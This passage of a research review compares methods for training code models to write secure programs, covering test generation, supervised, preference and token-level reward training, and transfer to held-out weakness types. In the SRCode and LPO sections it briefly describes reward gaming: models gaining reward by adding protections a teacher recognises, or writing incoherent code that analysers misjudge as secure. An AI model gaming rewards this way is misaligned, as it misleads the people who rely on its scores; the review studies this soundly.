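AuraForge addresses a different obstacle, the shortage of reliable security tests. Its system writes tests that check whether an attack succeeds, whereas developers' tests often check for a detail of their fix. On 635 secure solutions, the developers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7% and the generated tests wrongly rejected 2.8%. The two kinds caught almost the same share of vulnerable solutions, 98.3% and 98.6%. Wrong rejections matter in training because they discard or penalise secure code that differs from the developers' fix.

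The AuraForge team collected 679 tasks from 344 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They then used supervised training to fine-tune the small model Qwen 3.5 4B on 594 successful solutions from a stronger model, leaving reinforcement learning with the tasks' tests to future work. On SusVibes, correct and secure solutions rose from 4 to 11 of 186, while working solutions rose from 24 to 52. Before training, one in six working solutions was also secure. At that rate, better programming alone would have raised the number of correct and secure solutions to about 9. On 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks from projects kept out of training, correct and secure solutions rose from 0 to 7 and working solutions from 10 to 30.

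The training tasks cover 177 weakness types, so this is mainly evidence of transfer to new projects. After training, 21% of the small model's working SusVibes solutions were secure, not far below the 25% that the same study measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The small model was still less capable, producing a third as many working solutions.

SecPI, which also uses supervised training, raised the correct-and-secure rate by an average of 9.3 points on the single functions in CWEval, but by only 2.3 points on the whole applications in BaxBench. The models wrote each application without working as agents. Wang and colleagues, who developed SecPI, first had to train the models on BaxBench's format, and the 2.3-point gain is measured from the models' performance after that training. The strongest model, QwQ 32B, reached 22.0% on BaxBench, up from a starting rate that the paper gives as 18.2% in one place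 and 18.4% in another.

The secure share rose by about 23 points on both benchmarks, so the difference must lie in how many programs work. Suppose that 30% of a model's applications work and half of those are secure, so that 15% are both correct and secure. If the secure share rose to 73% and the number of working applications stayed the same, that rate would rise to 22%. A rate of only 17.3% would mean that the share of working applications had dropped to about 24%, a loss of one fifth. SecPI's security gain seems to carry over to larger programs, but an application has many more places where an added protection can break something.

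Some of what training achieves in repositories is also possible without it. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had a model write scripts that attack an agent's new code. Their system runs each script, checks that the new code caused any harmful effect, and reports successful attacks to the agent, which can revise its work up to five times. On SusVibes, this raised GPT-5.4's correct-and-secure rate from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three agent programs, and slightly more of its code worked. Three other models gained 3 to 5 points. The attacks help because they give the agent a concrete threat to respond to, not just the name of a weakness type. Le and colleagues also used the outcome of such attacks as a reward for reinforcement learning, but tested the trained models only on short tasks.

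## Which training choices go with transfer

SafeCoder and SecPI both use supervised fine-tuning. On weakness types outside the training data, SafeCoder gained almost nothing, while SecPI's correct-and-secure rate rose by 9 to 25 points. Supervised fine-tuning therefore can't explain the difference, but more specific choices might, such as what the training examples contain, which tokens the training signal acts on and how many weakness types the data cover.

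### Finding the flaw or being told

The best evidence concerns what the examples contain. In the SecPI study, Wang and colleagues compared three prompts, first as instructions to the untrained QwQ 32B and then as instructions to the teacher model that wrote the training examples. A generic prompt asked for code without vulnerabilities. SecPI's own prompt also told the model to identify possible weakness types, write working code and then check it for those types. A named-type prompt simply gave the correct types. On CWEval, the generic prompt and SecPI's prompt gave these results:

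| QwQ 32B | Correct-and-secure rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no security prompt | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Untrained, generic prompt | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Untrained, SecPI's prompt | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Trained on the teacher's answers to SecPI's prompt | 62.2% | 87.5% |

The named-type prompt worked best on the untrained model, but training on the teacher's answers to that prompt gave much worse results than training on the teacher's answers to SecPI's prompt. The model trained on the named-type answers also did much worse than the untrained model given the named-type prompt.

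One training task is to write a function that updates a Python package, where a careless solution would paste the package name into a shell command. Under the named-type prompt, the reasoning starts with "the requirement is to avoid OS Command Injection (CWE-78)" and moves directly to the defence. Under SecPI's prompt, it starts with how to run the installer, moves to the danger of an unchecked package name, and only then identifies CWE-78. It then covers input validation, downloads without integrity checks and certificate checking. Both programs validate the name and avoid the shell, so the examples differ mainly in how the reasoning reaches the defence.

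Wang and colleagues conclude that a student model learns the search only if its training examples show it. But the student may instead learn to name a weakness type without any basis for choosing one, because SecPI removes the security prompt before training and the examples still refer to a "requirement" that the student's task doesn't contain. Removing those references and retraining would help separate the two explanations.

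The result may also matter for PurpCode, since Wang and colleagues based the named-type prompt partly on the prompts of Liu and colleagues.

The choice of teacher matters too. When QwQ 32B was trained on its own answers to SecPI's prompt, its correct-and-secure rate rose to 56.8% and its secure share to 74.9%. No other model supplied security knowledge, so these gains support the habit view, in which the model already has much of the knowledge. But both figures are lower than the untrained model achieved when given the prompt. Only training on answers from the stronger teacher, DeepSeek R1, raised the model above that level, so R1 probably contributed better analysis or better code as well as the habit. With a third teacher, Qwen 32B-D, the secure share rose by 17.8 points but the correct-and-secure rate didn't change. All these scores are for CWEval as a whole, so they don't show which teacher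 helps most on held-out types.

### Training on the tokens that differ

SafeCoder applies its loss only to the tokens that a fix changes. On the pattern view, such a narrow signal should teach narrow lessons. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) aimed preference training at the same kind of tokens and got a very different result on new weakness types.

The DiSCo dataset contains 9,987 Python tasks written by GPT-4o and covers 431 weakness types. Each task has an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the flaw. The prompts combined 534 security issues, taken from MITRE's list and analyser documentation, with 75 libraries prone to misuse. GPT-4o then revised the secure programs using feedback from CodeQL and Bandit.

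A model first learns by supervised fine-tuning to write the explanation and the secure program. The second stage, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), uses this loss:

loss = −log σ( Δ − γ ) − α · Σ (1 − mₜ) · log P(sₜ)

Δ = β · [ Σ mₜ · log P(sₜ) / |s| − Σ mₜ · log P(vₜ) / |v| ]

As in SafeCoder, the mask m is 1 for tokens that differ between the secure program s and the vulnerable program v. The first part of the loss is ProSec's loss restricted to those tokens. The second part is the ordinary supervised loss on everything else, including the explanation.

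Suppose each program in the encryption key example has 20 tokens and only the key length differs. Hasan and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 5.4. If the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.3 and 1024 a probability of 0.6, the first part of the loss is 5.75. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, it is still 3.97. It drops to 0.69 only when 2048 is about 49,000 times as likely as 1024. Such strong pressure on a few tokens can damage the rest of the program, which the second part of the loss is meant to prevent.

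The results for StarCoder2-7B show the effect of each part. The security column gives the share of valid programs in which CodeQL or Bandit found an issue on SecurityEval:

| Training | Programs with an issue | Ordinary Python problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Supervised stage only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Preference training on all tokens | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
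| LPO without the second part of the loss | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Preference training on all tokens gave no improvement over the supervised stage, while localized preference optimization (LPO) cut the issues that remained after that stage by almost two thirds. But the version with the fewest issues was much worse at programming. Hasan and colleagues observed that without the second part of the loss, models tend to write incoherent code that analysers can wrongly classify as secure.

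For the held-out test, they removed every weakness type found in SecurityEval or a similar benchmark, LLMSecEval, from the training data and trained StarCoder2 again:

| Training | SecurityEval: programs with an issue | LLMSecEval: programs with an issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| LPO, tested types removed | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| LPO, all types | 11.4% | 12.6% |

With no training examples labelled with the tested weakness types, the model kept 88% to 89% of the improvement, while SafeCoder kept about 6% (1.6 of 25.3 points). Both methods use a mask, so a narrow training signal doesn't by itself prevent transfer.

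This is still weak support for the habit view. Hasan and colleagues split the data by exact type number, and a list of more than 400 types contains many types closely related to the ones they removed. They credit the dataset's wide coverage and note that weakness types are intertwined. Held-out flaws could also have entered through the revisions, because CodeQL and Bandit reported every issue they found in a secure program, including those outside the type the task was written for. The same two analysers also produced the test scores, with no check that the programs worked.

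The experiment also can't show whether the mask helps with transfer. Hasan and colleagues ran the held-out test only on models trained with LPO, so a model trained with just the supervised stage might have kept a similar share of its own, smaller improvement.

### Rewarding individual tokens

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, SRCode, starts with supervised training on finding and repairing vulnerabilities. It then uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that can take a separate reward for every token, whereas PurpCode's GRPO grades each attempt as a whole. A large teacher model marks the tokens that implement a protection and judges whether the program is vulnerable. The reward for token t is

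rₜ = general reward + 0.2 · pₜ − c / L

where p is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest, L is the number of tokens in the program, and c is a penalty that depends on the number and severity of its vulnerabilities.

Suppose a vulnerable program has 200 tokens, six of which belong to a correct bounds check. If the study's cap of 0.2 on penalties applies to the whole program, each token loses 0.001 and each of the six gains 0.2. Excluding the general reward, the program's total reward is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. A model could therefore gain more by adding protections that the teacher recognises than by removing the remaining flaw, which is the kind of learning the pattern view predicts.

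SRCode still did well on exploit tests. On CWEval's 52 C and C++ tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct-and-secure rate was 28.9% before training and 32.7% after the supervised stage. Adding PPO with only the general reward lowered the rate to 30.8%, while PPO with both general and token rewards raised it to 38.5%, equivalent to four more tasks than with the general reward alone. Quan and colleagues attribute this gain to the finer detail of the token rewards. But the version without token rewards also lost the teacher's verdict on each program, which may explain part of the gain. A fairer control would keep that verdict and turn it into one score for the whole program.

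SRCode's training data cover 14 weakness types, and the study has no test on held-out types. The training concentrates on C and C++, but the study also tests the model on CWEval's Python tasks, where its rate rose from 45.0% to 54.2%. This is some of the only exploit-test evidence on whether a security reward helps in a new language, but the gain amounts to about two tasks, and the supervised stage alone had raised the rate to 47.8%.

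Quan and colleagues also tested three models on C and C++ after training them on DiSCo, whose examples are all in Python. CodeQL scores on CodeLMSec rose by 3 to 27 points, but the correct-and-secure rate on CWEval fell by 4 to 6 points. Although each drop is only two or three tasks, the results are a reason to doubt that LPO's large held-out gain would also appear in exploit tests.

### Rewarding analysis and working code

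REAL, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, also uses PPO, but with a score for the whole program. The reward is the average of two parts:

reward = ½ · (1 if the detector finds nothing, otherwise 0) + ½ · share of functional tests passed

A program that doesn't run gets −1. A program that passes every functional test but contains SQL injection gets 0.5, and so does a secure program that fails every test.

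Yao and colleagues built their own static detector, which mostly checks whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation without passing through a recognised safeguard. Unlike SecCoderX's judge, it can penalise more than one type of flaw on the same task. Because the same rule covers SQL injection, command injection and path traversal, a model might learn to clean outside text in general. That would help it avoid log injection but not short encryption keys.

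They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in several ways on two sets of tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 weakness types, and SafeSQL covers only SQL injection:

| Training | SecCodePLT+: working | SecCodePLT+: no findings | SecCodePLT+: both | SafeSQL: working | SafeSQL: no findings | SafeSQL: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Supervised, on secure solutions | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
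| Reward for functional tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Reward for the detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both rewards | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Most studies lack a control like the model trained with only a functional reward. On SecCodePLT+, that reward alone raised the combined score by 18 points, compared with 51 for the full reward. On SafeSQL, training with only the functional reward nearly eliminated secure queries, since pasting input into a query passes functional tests. Comparing a security-trained model only with the untrained one can therefore overstate or understate what the security reward contributed.

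REAL also compares supervised and reward training on the same model and tasks. On SecCodePLT+, supervised training produced more working code, while the combined reward produced far more code that the detector did not flag. On SafeSQL, the combined reward did better on both measures. But the same detector supplied the reward and scored the results. A 7B model trained with rewards from security tests reached 31.7% on the combined SecCodePLT+ measure, compared with 61.6% for the detector-trained model. This comparison has the same problem, and without scores on the security tests for both models, the gap may mostly show that training on a detector improves results under that detector.

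The test tasks come from the same two collections as the training tasks, and Yao and colleagues don't report testing on held-out weakness types or other languages. In Kadam's re-evaluation, the Gemma models, which were trained with a similar reward, showed clear gains when measured with analysers but not when measured with exploit tests.

### How many weakness types to cover

REAL's main benchmark covers 17 weakness types, SecCoderX's training list covers 24 and PurpCode's covers 90. We can't tell from these projects whether longer lists lead to more transfer, because the projects also differ in base model, programming languages, checker and number of training stages, any of which could change the result.

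The papers also count weakness types differently. For SecPI, a language model predicted which types might apply to each problem, and Wang and colleagues give the total as 78 in one place and 100 in another. A dataset can also cover many types with few tasks for each. DiSCo has about 23 tasks per type, compared with about 1,000 for SecCoderX.

A longer list of training types also makes an exact-number test easier, because each held-out type has more relatives left in the training data. This alone could explain DiSCo's good result. But in SecPI's held-out experiment, the injection group contains only 27 types, about as many as SafeCoder's 25, and the model still improved on memory safety. A long list therefore doesn't seem necessary for transfer, at least for a reasoning model that learns from written analyses.

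SecPI also needed little data. Training on a random third of the problems (437) raised the correct-and-secure rate by almost 10 points, compared with 14 for the full set. But a random third probably contains much the same mix of common weakness types, so this tests the amount of data rather than its breadth. To test breadth, researchers could spread a fixed total of 2,400 examples over 10, 40 or 160 types and test on the same distant held-out types each time. They would need to repeat this with several random selections of training types, since the result could depend on which types were chosen.

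### The missing comparison

None of these studies uses exploit tests to compare supervised, preference and reward training on weakness types far from those seen in training. Chen and colleagues compared supervised training with self-play on new weakness types but didn't check whether the code worked. SecureVibe's reward stage starts from its supervised model, so it tests the effect of adding reward training to supervised training rather than replacing it.

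A suitable experiment would start with one reasoning model and about 2,000 tasks in which only injection flaws are likely, each with functional and exploit tests. The model would make eight attempts at every task, and the tests would sort them into secure, working but insecure, and broken. All the training methods could then draw on the same tests:

| Version | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitate the secure attempts |
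| Preference | Prefer a secure attempt to a working but insecure one |
| Reward | Make new attempts, with the full reward only for working and secure code |
| Control | Make new attempts, with a reward only for working code |

Training each version twice, once with a written analysis before the code and once with code alone, would measure how much the analysis matters. Reward training produces many more attempts than the other methods use, so the comparison should include a supervised version trained on equally many attempts.

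The held-out tasks should include memory errors as well as flaws that need no hostile input, such as short encryption keys. Before training, researchers should confirm that the model can avoid each flaw when prompted to. If the versions with a written analysis improved on these tasks under every training method, and the versions without one didn't, the content of the training would matter more than the algorithm. If only the reward-trained versions improved, learning from the model's own new attempts would be the more likely cause.

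Existing benchmarks are too small for this. Suppose two versions get different results on a share d of the tasks, and the true difference between their success rates is δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the number of tasks needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

If d is 15% and δ is 5 points, n is about 460. With CWEval's 119 tasks, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, even if every task involved a held-out weakness type.
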